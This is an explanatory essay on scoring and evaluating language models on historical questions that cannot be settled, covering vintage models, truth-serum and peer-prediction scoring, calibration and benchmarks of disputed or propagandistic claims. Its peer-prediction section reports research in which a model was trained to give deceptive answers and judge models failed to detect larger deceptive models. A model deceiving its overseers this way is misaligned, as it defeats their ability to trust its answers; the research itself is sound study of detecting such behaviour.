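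Another solution is to use a vintage model, which is trained, at least in principle, only on text written up to a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presented one with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Its training data was 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

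They then measured how surprised talkie was by nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. If a model gives a piece of text the probability p, its surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂ p

Text with a probability of 1 in 4 has a surprise of 2 bits, and text with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of about 10 bits. Levine and colleagues divided each description's total surprise by its length. The average rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

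This measures how unexpected the wording is, as well as the event. A model trained only on text up to 1930 may assign a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast because of its vocabulary, even if the event was easy to foresee. To separate the two, researchers could pair each true description with a false one in similar words, such as the same election with a different winner, and check which the model rates as more probable.

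Some modern text also got into the model's training data. When someone asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such text can come from a wrongly dated document or a later editor's introduction, and the filter that Levine and colleagues built did not catch all of it. They also used current Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it in later training, which added another modern influence. A test of foresight has to exclude any event that might have leaked, since a low surprise score for the founding of the United Nations could reflect leaked text.

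Even a perfectly clean vintage model would be predicting what happened, which is different from knowing what would have happened. Suppose a model trained on text up to 1913 has learned that Europe is equally likely to be tense or calm the following year. In a tense Europe there is an 80% chance that someone assassinates an archduke and a 60% chance of war. In a calm Europe the chances are 20% and 10%. Suppose also that the assassination makes no difference to whether war comes. The model would then correctly predict war in 50% of the cases with an assassination and in only 20% of those without one:

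| | Share of these cases that are tense | Chance of war |
|---|---:|---:|
| With an assassination | 80% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% |
| Without an assassination | 20% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% |

The assassination is only a sign that Europe is tense, so preventing it would not have changed the chance of war. Anyone who read these figures as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that preventing it would have cut that chance from 50% to 20%. Lee and colleagues separate correlation from causation in their simulations by sometimes observing that something happened in a game and sometimes making it happen, whereas a vintage model can learn only from observations.

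A vintage model could still be useful to historians of 1914. Its training data doesn't include how the crisis ended, so hindsight can't bias its forecasts. Those forecasts might show how likely a war looked to people who relied on published writing, though the data would lack most of the leaders' secret plans.

Testing how well models predict hidden documents can't help settle a permanently underdetermined claim. If the claim is about the cause of a fire, for example, a model that answers "arson" and one that answers "accident" would predict every hidden document equally well.

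### Rewarding answers that are more common than people expect

In 2004 the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published a way to score answers that needs no evidence about the event at all. His "Bayesian truth serum" asks each respondent two things: what they think the answer is, and what share of the other respondents they think will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k earns

score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

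Here xₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the average share that respondents predicted for it (a geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms). In the second part, yⱼ is this respondent's own prediction for each answer j, and α sets how much predictions count. The second part is meant to make people predict carefully, since it is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) explains that the first part is the interesting one because it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

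Suppose specialists vote on the burned town:

| Answer | Share who gave it | Predicted share | First part of the score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arson | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
| Accident | 60% | 75% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 |

If everyone made the same prediction and α is 1, the second part subtracts 0.05 from each respondent's score. Those who said "arson" then score about 0.42 and those who said "accident" about −0.28, even though most respondents said "accident".

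This should make people honest because they tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Suppose everyone knows that the excavation reports will convince either 70% or 30% of specialists that the fire was arson, with equal probability. A specialist who is convinced should think there is a 70% chance that she is in the larger group, so she expects 58% of her colleagues to agree with her. A specialist who isn't convinced expects only 42% to say "arson". People on each side therefore think the other side underestimates how many specialists agree with them. In a large group of honest respondents, the convinced specialist can expect about 0.07 from the first part of the score if she says "arson" and about −0.22 if she switches to "accident".

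The calculation depends on a large group, on everyone else answering honestly, and on respondents who start from the same assumptions. It also shows only that honest answers score higher. The 40% who said "arson" scored higher because their colleagues had underestimated how many people would give that answer, and a vote based on the same physical evidence can't make arson more likely.

A surprisingly common answer is sometimes more likely to be true. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida. People who know the answer usually know that most others will say Florida, while those who guess Florida may hardly consider Maine. Suppose 20% of people answer Maine and predict that 20% will, while the rest predict 5%. The geometric mean of the predictions is then about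 6.6%, and Maine scores about 1.1 even though four out of five people got the question wrong.

This works because some respondents know both the answer and the mistake that others will make. Goel adapted the idea to single language models by dividing the probability of an answer after a question by its probability after a bare question mark. This favours answers that the question makes more likely over answers that are simply common in the training text. For example, many people believe that Adam and Eve ate an apple, but the Bible doesn't name the fruit. On TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models by up to 24 percentage points. The models are old, and Goel limited the claim to questions with clearly right and wrong answers. Nobody has the kind of extra knowledge about the burned town that some respondents have about Maine.

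### Using one model's answer to predict another's

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps predict other respondents' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to test and train language models. They give several models the same question and then assign three roles:

1. The source is the model whose answer they are scoring.
2. The target is a model whose answer they want to predict.
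3. The expert is another model, often a very small one, which estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it.

The source earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Qiu and colleagues repeat this for every pair of source and target and for every expert, and combine the results. If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 10% to 30%, the source scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the source scores about −0.7. The expert doesn't have to know whether either answer is correct. They then pair the best-scoring and worst-scoring answers to each question and train the model to prefer the higher-scoring one.

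They prove two theorems. The first applies when all the models and experts start from the same probabilities. It states that if everyone else is honest, no model can expect a higher score by misreporting its own answer, and that no other stable arrangement pays anyone more. The second allows for different starting points, provided that the differences are limited and that there are many models and experts. It guarantees only that a model can't gain more than a small amount, ε, by being dishonest. The number of models and the number of experts must each be at least

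(16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L limits how far the starting probabilities differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a yes-or-no question with I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,300 models and 1,300 experts. The main experiments used four models and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain why they worked.

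Peer prediction scores worked well in some respects. Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and set the answer keys aside. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert model used for scoring was about 60 times smaller. Retraining on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

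Other experiments tested whether scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers' explanation is that a capable expert can mostly work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to depend on the source. A misleading source therefore does more damage to the weak expert's predictions and gets a lower score.

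### What if the peers share a mistake?

Respondents who share an error can predict one another very well. Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the problem with students who grade one another's essays. In their example, a student who reads for quality recognises it correctly 70% of the time, while one who only checks the writing style recognises good writing 90% of the time. Two students who judge quality will therefore agree on 58% of essays, and two who check only style will agree on 82%. Good and bad essays are equally common, so the average peer prediction score, for respondents who agree with probability a, is

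ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

This gives about 0.013 for judging quality and 0.22 for checking style. The students earn about 17 times as much for the easier task, although the teacher wanted them to judge quality.

The theorems don't rule this out, because they compare reporting one's own answer with distorting it and don't cover how a respondent should reach that answer. Language models that have all read the same 1,000 web pages attributing a fire to arson can honestly answer "arson" and help predict one another's answers. A model that weighed the excavation reports and answered "the evidence fits both" might score lower. It could make up some of the difference by adding that many websites attribute the fire to arson because of a television documentary, since that would help the expert predict the other answers.

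Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying more for information that is harder to obtain. Their method assumes that better-informed people know what less-informed people will say, as someone who knows about Maine also knows about Florida. It can then reward respondents for agreement that the popular answer doesn't explain. But this works only if some respondents have looked beyond the popular answer, and a group of experts who all trained under the same teacher may include none who have.

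Qiu and colleagues tested a related problem by varying how many of four models were deceptive. With one expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when they were in the minority, but better when they made up at least half the group. The method worked better with a smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. They also got good results with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, so the method does more than reward similarity. Their theorems don't cover models that collude.

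They used the answer keys afterwards to see how well the scores had tracked accuracy. The correlation varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Correlation between peer score and accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities, and in general knowledge, higher scores tended to accompany lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in the sciences because models start from more similar assumptions there. Popular misconceptions may also be more common in general knowledge, which would fit the objection about shared errors.

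All the questions in this test had known answers, as did all the questions used to test Goel's method. Without known answers, no one could have checked whether the scores tracked the truth. The results in the table therefore come from the easier kind of humanities question, the kind that can go in an exam with an answer key. They give no reason to expect better results on questions about Constantine's motives.

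### Predicting another group, or the last price

Reciprocal scoring asks two groups of skilled forecasters the same question and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median answer. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others proposed it in 2021 for questions that may never have an answer. Suppose a historian has to predict another careful group's median estimate of the chance of war without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. If she thinks the group has the same documents and no particular bias, her own best estimate is a sensible prediction. If she knows that most of them follow Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany's leaders bore the main responsibility for the war, she will score higher by allowing for their views than by giving her own estimate.

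A self-resolving prediction market pays people for moving a price towards the price at which the market later closes. Each trader sees the current probability and may change it, and after each trade there is a small chance that the market ends. The final probability then stands in for the outcome. For example, if a trader raises the probability of arson from 50% to 70% and the market closes at 80%, one common scoring rule pays

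0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17

If the market closes at 40%, she loses about 0.17. Traders who can't tell when the market will end have a reason to reveal what they know, because later traders can use it and move the price further in the same direction. But the closing price reflects only the last trader's opinion, so if everyone expects later traders to believe the documentary, everyone can profit by trading as if it were true before the others do.

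These methods are probably most useful when the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people, such as archaeologists who have each dug in a different part of the town, but neither method can supply knowledge that nobody has.

### Checking a model against itself

Consistency checks don't depend on peers, because they compare a model's answers with one another. We have already seen that probabilities of 70% for arson and 50% for an accident can't both be right if these are the only possibilities. Researchers can also check how a model expects to change its mind. Suppose a model gives arson a probability of 60%. It thinks there is an even chance that a certain letter is genuine, and would raise the probability to 90% if it is and lower it to 50% if it isn't. On average it expects to end up at

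0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

It should therefore already be at 70%, or change one of its other figures. We can spot the error without knowing whether the letter is genuine. Lee and colleagues mention several recent studies that test in this way whether language models revise their beliefs in line with Bayes' theorem.

Evaluators can also check counterfactual estimates for consistency. They can ask a model how likely war was in August 1914 without the assassination, then ask separately about each way it could have been avoided: a missed shot, a cancelled visit, and a bomb that injured only bystanders. The overall estimate should lie within the range of the separate ones.

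The weakness of these checks is that many different answers can pass them. A model that answered 70% and 50% could correct itself to 70% and 30% or to 50% and 50%, and either would be consistent. Training for consistency could even move a good estimate towards a bad one. In one comparison, Qiu and colleagues found that a consistency-based score was only weakly correlated with whether an answer was right, at between −0.02 and 0.15 depending on the size of the judge model. Peer prediction reached 0.19 with its best expert but fell to −0.16 with its largest one, and the largest judge model reached 0.24. Even useful scores tend to have low correlations with a simple right or wrong, but these results do suggest that a consistent answer is far from certain to be correct.

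### Does good calibration carry over?

Perhaps developers could train a model to be well calibrated on questions whose answers can be checked and hope that it stays well calibrated on the rest. Research on people gives limited support for this. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock describes the transfer of calibration training as "somewhat on the modest side". He advises people to practise on judgements very similar to those they care about, and thinks that training carries over better when people understand what calibration is. Moore told Quartz that in his research people who overcame overconfidence in one field didn't always overcome it in another.

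Language models are now good enough forecasters for the question to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger works, concluded in July 2026 that they had probably matched superforecasters on its test of real events. But calibration errors in simulations may carry over to real data too. Lee and colleagues found that models badly underestimated how high values could go in both the game Freeciv and historical measles data. They asked models for a number that the true value would have only a 25% chance of exceeding. In long-range Freeciv forecasts, the true value exceeded it 56% of the time. In 20-week forecasts of measles cases in American states, based on figures from 1928 to 1962, the true value exceeded it 82% of the time.

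A correction that improves forecasts for one kind of question can worsen them for another. In Freeciv, the models' probabilities were on average too high for rare events and too low for moderately likely ones. Some of this pattern comes from how Lee and colleagues sorted the questions, since a forecaster who gave every event a 25% chance would show it too. But a developer who noticed only the rare events and trained the models to lower all their probabilities would make the forecasts for moderately likely events worse.

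Developers could measure transfer more directly by leaving whole kinds of historical question out of training. For example, they could train a model's calibration on dates and places, then test it on authorship disputes that later discoveries settled and on private intentions that a diary later revealed. If the model is about as well calibrated on intentions as on dates, developers have some reason to trust its probabilities about a motive for which no diary survives. If its calibration gets worse as the questions become less like those in training, they should expect it to be even worse on such a motive, though they can't measure how much worse.

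## How do current language models handle disputed claims?

When published sources disagree about a fact, language models often give only one version. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions that each have at least two published answers. The best of 32 models gave both answers only 52.4% of the time.

Pan and colleagues looked for questions in web pages that developers' usual quality filters throw out, choosing these pages for their many obscure facts. A language model compared pages on the same subject and flagged those that contradicted each other. For example, one page reported 78 votes in favour of a bill in New Zealand's parliament, and another reported 80. A second model wrote 8,254 questions about 4,127 of these conflicts. An AI agent then looked for independent, reputable sources for each answer, and human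 reviewers checked the results, which left about 13% of the questions.

The models had to answer from memory and were instructed to state every value they could recall if reputable sources disagreed. Few ordinary users would think to ask for this. A judge model sorted the answers, and its verdicts matched human annotators' in 90% to 93% of cases.

| Model | Gave both answers | Gave only one | Gave neither, or a wrong one |
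|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The leading models almost always gave at least one of the two answers. They also missed different answers, so picking the best response to each question from all 32 models would yield both answers for 81.2% of the questions. No model gave both for the remaining 206. Developers have released stronger models since this test.

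Older models did badly even when they didn't have to remember anything. *WikiContradict* (2024) gave models contradictory passages from Wikipedia. In one set of runs, GPT-4's answers were fully correct 15% of the time and partly correct 73.5% of the time.

In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. They focused on facts that depend on which sources and authorities a person recognises, such as which country a village is in when two governments claim it. None of the models reliably acknowledged the disputes.

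### Size, reasoning and repetition

Larger models are more likely to have learned both answers to a question, but the increase is greater for learning only one. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model, the share of questions with both answers learned rose by about 31 percentage points, while the share with only one rose by 42.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers had mixed effects. In ElephantBench, it raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 0.7 to 4.4 points for the larger Qwen3.5 models, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest. Fane and Surdeanu found that reasoning did more harm than good.

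A lower score does not always mean a worse answer, though. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a small model without reasoning gave both 1817 and 1818 as the birth year of Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist. With reasoning, it settled on 1818 and lost marks, although 1818 is probably right. Douglass was born into slavery, never knew his exact age, and came to believe he was born in 1817. The biographer Dickson Preston later found a slaveholder's ledger that records the birth in February 1818. Reasoning may lead models to ignore real disputes or to reject weak claims, and a count of acknowledged disputes can't distinguish between the two.

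Pan and colleagues also counted how many pages in a public collection of web text supported each answer. When the less common answer appeared on many more pages (one standard deviation more, on a logarithmic scale), models gave both answers about 15 points more often. When the more common answer had a similar increase, models gave both answers about 4 points less often, and the increase mostly helped models that would otherwise have recalled nothing. These are correlations, and the collection only approximates the models' actual training data, which developers rarely disclose. If repetition does cause the improvement, repeating a rumour would work equally well, because models learn what people repeat, whether or not experts agree with it.

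### When one version is propaganda

Stating every published version is a poor goal if a government or a political movement invented one of them. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, to test whether models repeat invented versions. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, mostly from the twentieth century. For each event they wrote a factual summary, based on mainstream scholarship, and a revisionist one, based on a documented distortion. In 1957, for example, a waste tank exploded in the Urals and spread radiation over nearby villages, but Soviet officials either said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

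A language model turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a debate. It also wrote a second set that pushed for the revisionist version, for instance by requesting a patriotic perspective or a defence against "false accusations". Five mid-sized models answered the requests, and three other models voted on whether each answer was closer to the factual summary.

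| Model | Non-factual answers to neutral requests | Non-factual answers when asked for the revisionist version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When the request was neutral, the models rarely endorsed the revisionist version outright, and such answers made up between 0.8% and 4.2% of the non-factual ones. More often, the models left out or softened the worst facts, as when someone calls a famine caused by the state "agricultural difficulties". Short or ceremonial formats, such as social media posts and museum labels, had the highest rates, while fact-checks and textbook chapters had some of the lowest.

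The high rates in the last column mainly show that the models did what the user asked. A one-sided speech doesn't deceive the person who requested it, but it may deceive the audience.

All these figures are rough. No professional historian helped choose the events or write the summaries. The judges' ratings often differed, with one classifying 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers as non-factual and another 28%. Ortu and colleagues compared the judges with people, all graduate students in language technology, on only 30 answers. Seven countries account for 84% of the events, and Iran, which has the highest rate, has only one event.

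Some of the failures also have nothing to do with revisionism. When asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without being told which one, the model invented a burst dam. This was a serious error, but no government was promoting that story. The five models are also old and fairly small, so these rates may be a poor guide to the best current models.

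### How the same answer can pass one test and fail another

ElephantBench gives full marks for stating both versions, and Fane and Surdeanu also check whether the answer acknowledges the dispute. In HistoricalMisinfo, an answer that treats both versions as equally valid fails for false balance, even when the user asks for one paragraph supporting a claim and one opposing it. A model that writes those two paragraphs must also make clear which side is right to pass. The judges found false balance in 45% of Grok-3-mini's non-factual answers.

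Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, and the claim that he was born in Kenya is a well-known political falsehood. But three of the released questions for *Blind Men and the Elephant* list Kenya, or its city Mombasa, as a correct answer alongside the true one. The agent that checked the answers may have been misled by pages debunking the rumour, which repeat it. The questions ask what "reports" or "sources" say, and some did say Kenya, but counting those answers as correct means a model has to mention the rumour to get full marks.

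The scoring rules of the two tests would treat four possible answers like this:

| Answer | ElephantBench | HistoricalMisinfo |
|---|---|---|
| "Honolulu." | Partial | Pass |
| "Kenya." | Partial | Fail |
| "Sources disagree. Some say Honolulu and others say Kenya." | Complete | Fail |
| "Honolulu. The claim that he was born in Kenya is false." | Probably complete | Pass |

The last answer does well on both tests because it mentions the false version and rejects it. But a model can't answer this way when the evidence is balanced. Suppose HistoricalMisinfo included the burned town, with arson as the factual version and the rulers' story of an accident as the revisionist one. A model would fail for giving the most accurate answer, which is that the surviving evidence fits both versions.

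Where historians debate how something happened, Ortu and colleagues told the judges to accept other plausible explanations, provided these don't absolve the perpetrator. But how much responsibility someone bears is often part of the debate, as it is for the outbreak of the First World War.

### Telling a live dispute from a manufactured one

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a dispute is live. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) looked for disputable facts in reversed Wikipedia edits, and removed edits by anonymous users to filter out vandalism. But registered users can also promote a falsehood for years.

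Disagreement among models is no better as a guide. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims, submitted by users of a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. The models' ratings differed on 63% of the claims. Some of these differences may be only one step on the scale, and others may be mistakes. Kosta Jordanov runs the company behind the platform, which could benefit from showing that people shouldn't rely on a single model.

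A better test would record who holds each version, what evidence they give, and whether their sources are independent. The dispute is probably manufactured if specialists with varied backgrounds almost all reject a version and its supporters share a political interest, but probably genuine if specialists who share no such interest are divided.

The specialists would have to judge each claim separately, because the same event can involve both kinds of dispute. HistoricalMisinfo rightly treats Holocaust denial as a distortion, but historians of the Holocaust still disagree about when Hitler decided to kill all the Jews of Europe. Christopher Browning puts the decision in the autumn of 1941, and Christian Gerlach in December. No written order from Hitler survives, so a model that presents both views on the timing is accurate.

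The test should mix live and manufactured disputes in similar wording, so that a model can't do well by treating them all the same way. Suppose it has 100 evenly balanced live disputes and 100 manufactured ones. A model that always presents both sides as equal would get all the live disputes right and all the manufactured ones wrong, and a model that always picks the mainstream version would do the reverse. Both would score 50%, though each could score 100% on a test with only one kind of dispute. Researchers should report the scores for each kind separately, because an average doesn't show which mistake a model makes.

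Graders should also penalise errors in both directions. HistoricalMisinfo instructed its judges to penalise answers that understate the number of victims, but not those that exceed the figure in the factual summary. This is understandable, because governments usually try to minimise their crimes, but a model trained with such a rule could learn that exaggeration is safe.

Finally, each question needs a date, because a discovery can change the accurate answer, as it did for the NIST seeds.

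### How many of these questions are underdetermined?

Most of the ElephantBench questions are not underdetermined. Pan and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause and found that about 42% of the questions involve differences in scope or definition. For example, the death toll of the Columbine school shooting is 13 or 15, depending on whether it includes the two gunmen. A quarter involve changes over time or unclear boundaries between events, and 8% involve measurements or estimates. Only about a quarter involve sources that directly contradict each other.

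Mother Teresa's birth date, the main example in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, isn't really disputed either. The listed answers are 26 and 27 August 1910. Models that gave both usually explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, which she considered her true birthday. That explanation is helpful, but a model that answers only "26 August" is right, and ElephantBench counts its answer as incomplete. Leo Tolstoy's two birth dates, 28 August and 9 September 1828, are the same day in the Julian and Gregorian calendars. The official record of New Zealand's parliament can settle how many votes the bill received.

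Earlier research also found that many apparent conflicts about facts were about the meanings of words. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (2025) asked nine models whether 250 Wikidata facts, each paired with a Wikipedia summary, were true. On average, the models rejected 24.6% of the facts. The researchers attributed about two-fifths of these rejections (9.7% of all the facts) to a different understanding of the words.

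A few ElephantBench questions come close to being permanently impossible to settle from the evidence. Records show that Shakespeare was baptised on 26 April 1564, but no record of his birth survives. One question about his birth date lists two answers, "unknown" and the traditional "23 April 1564". A model that answers only "unknown" would get partial credit, although that is the most accurate short answer.

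The death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic is also uncertain, because many places kept poor records or none. When the listed answers were 50 million and more than 100 million, 30 of the 32 models gave both. Across all questions about measurements and estimates, models gave complete answers 39% of the time, compared with 18% when sources contradicted each other directly. This may be because writers on the pandemic often give a range, while a web page with the wrong vote count doesn't include the right one. If so, models may be better at reporting uncertainty that experts have already described than the overall scores suggest.

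These questions are still mostly about dates and quantities. Neither ElephantBench nor HistoricalMisinfo systematically tests counterfactuals, private motives or what an author meant.

### Interpreting the past

Researchers have tested language models' knowledge of history more often than their ability to interpret it. The 2024 test by Hauser and colleagues, for example, covered the features of past societies, and the more capable models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, models could answer only "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" or "absent". A model could therefore indicate that scholars were relying on inference, but not that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

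*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history benchmarks. Scores fell sharply when the questions were unlikely to have been in the training data, when they covered the whole world instead of mainly the West, and when models had to write answers instead of choosing from a list. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognising patterns, but that even the leading ones can't do historical reasoning. He submitted the review in November 2025, so this conclusion doesn't cover models released in 2026.

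Some of those newer models do very well on written answers. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025, which include essays and short questions about maps, photographs and documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. The exams and their answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But the models did worst on questions about details of Polish history, particularly under communism, and Trzoss and colleagues think memorised answers would have produced a different pattern.

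The models' individual mistakes are more informative than their average scores. One question was which of several documents was written first. Most of the models identified the documents but couldn't put them in order. On a similar question, six of the eight models ordered the documents by the events they described instead of by when they were written. That is a basic error for a historian, since a chronicle of an early king may have been written long after a letter about his great-grandson. The other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, avoided the error on that question.

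The essays showed problems with both the models and the marking. Some topics stated a thesis that a good essay should have argued against. GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two-thirds of its attempts, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 argued against it in 78% of its attempts. Essays that took the wrong side still averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side. A developer who used these marks as a reward would train a model to write persuasively for whichever side the question suggested. Developers can test for this by giving the model the thesis and its opposite in separate conversations and checking whether it agrees with both.

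## How should a model tell a reader that a question cannot be settled?

A model can mislead readers about an unsettled question through two opposite errors, false certainty and false balance. False certainty means stating an answer as fact when the evidence doesn't establish it, such as writing "it was arson" about the burned town. False balance means presenting claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The charcoal leaves no serious doubt that the town burned, so writing that historians disagree about whether it did would be false balance.

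A developer who worried only about false certainty might train a model to add "historians disagree, and we may never know" to every answer about the past. This hedge would be accurate for Constantine's motives, but it would create false balance on questions with clear answers, such as whether the Holocaust happened. Readers also couldn't use it to distinguish open questions from settled ones, because it would follow both.

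### Ways to express uncertainty

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | "There is a 60% chance that the fire was arson." | It can look more precise than the evidence behind it |
| Range | "The empire had between 50 and 150 million people at its peak." | Readers may not know what the range covers |
| Verbal term | "The fire was probably arson." | People interpret the same word differently |
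| Weighted rival views | "Most specialists blame an accident, but a few argue for arson." | The share of experts who hold a view is not its probability |
| Conditional answer | "If merchants never stored pitch by the gate, it was probably arson." | Readers still need to know whether the condition is true |

Verbal terms for probability sound natural, but they can hide large disagreements. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia that year. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

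Numbers avoid that problem but have another. A 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads rests on a great deal of knowledge about coins. A 50% chance that war would have come in August 1914 without the assassination may mean only that someone has no idea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales to keep such cases apart:

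- Likelihood is how probable something is. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" means at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" means between 33% and 66%.
- Confidence is how far the panel trusts a finding, from very low to very high. Its authors judge this by how good the evidence is and how well experts agree.

On these scales, a coin landing heads is "about as likely as not" with very high confidence, while war in 1914 might be "about as likely as not" with low confidence. The IPCC mostly reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence. A model that followed this practice would seldom give a percentage for a historical counterfactual, and would mark the figure as low-confidence if a user insisted on one.

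Nguyen (2024) draws on the IPCC's methods to argue that scientists who advise governments shouldn't present a computer model's raw output as a projection about the real world. They should also say how far they trust the output and explain how they reached that judgement. Language models need the same treatment. If a model answers "war" in 60 of 100 attempts at a question about Europe, the 60% describes the model's answers, and someone still has to argue that it is evidence about Europe. The IPCC's scheme has critics, and Harris's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, assesses proposals to replace it with a substantially different one.

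For a permanently underdetermined claim, it is better to measure confidence by how far reasonable people's estimates differ. Measuring it by how much new evidence might change the probability doesn't work, because the probability may never move. The two scholars of the burned town put arson at 94% and 63% after the discovery of the pitch, so a model could report both figures, or write "probably arson, though how probable depends on what you assumed before the dig".

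Under Wikipedia's rule for weighting rival views, an article should represent every significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Views held by a tiny minority usually get no space in a general article, and popularity among editors or the public doesn't count. This protects readers from a rumour that 1,000 websites have copied, but it measures acceptance in reliable sources, not truth. In 1980 the rule would have given most of an article on the cause of ulcers to stomach acid, though researchers later found that a bacterium causes many of them.

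### Which format suits which question

Percentages are a poor way to divide responsibility among causes. "The alliances were 60% of the cause of the war and the assassination was 40%" makes little sense if both were necessary for the war. Saying what each cause explains is more helpful, for instance that the assassination explains the timing and the alliances explain how the war spread. A range is useful when there is data on many similar cases. For the sprayed plants, "between 50% and 75%" was the narrowest range the experiment could support, and any single figure would have required another assumption.

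Counterfactual questions usually need conditional answers because they leave so much open. For example, a question about what would have happened if an assassination had failed leaves open how it failed. Once the model has stated the condition, a word like "probably" is often precise enough.

Assigning weights to competing interpretations works best when the model also states what would make each one correct. If a reader asks whether the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* are real, the model could say what Henry James probably intended and which readings the text allows. If it said only "There is a 70% chance that the ghosts are real", the reader wouldn't know what the probability referred to.

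### Do models' words match their confidence?

In 2025 Gabrielle Liu and colleagues tested whether language models hedge when they are unsure, by comparing how decisively a model worded an answer with how consistently it gave that answer when asked again. The models mostly did badly. Asking them to express uncertainty helped only a little, and some methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy made its wording a worse guide to its confidence. Instructions based on how people monitor their own thinking improved the match between wording and confidence by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers to the originals 83% of the time.

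Numerical estimates can be overconfident as well, as they were in the measles forecasts that Lee and colleagues collected.

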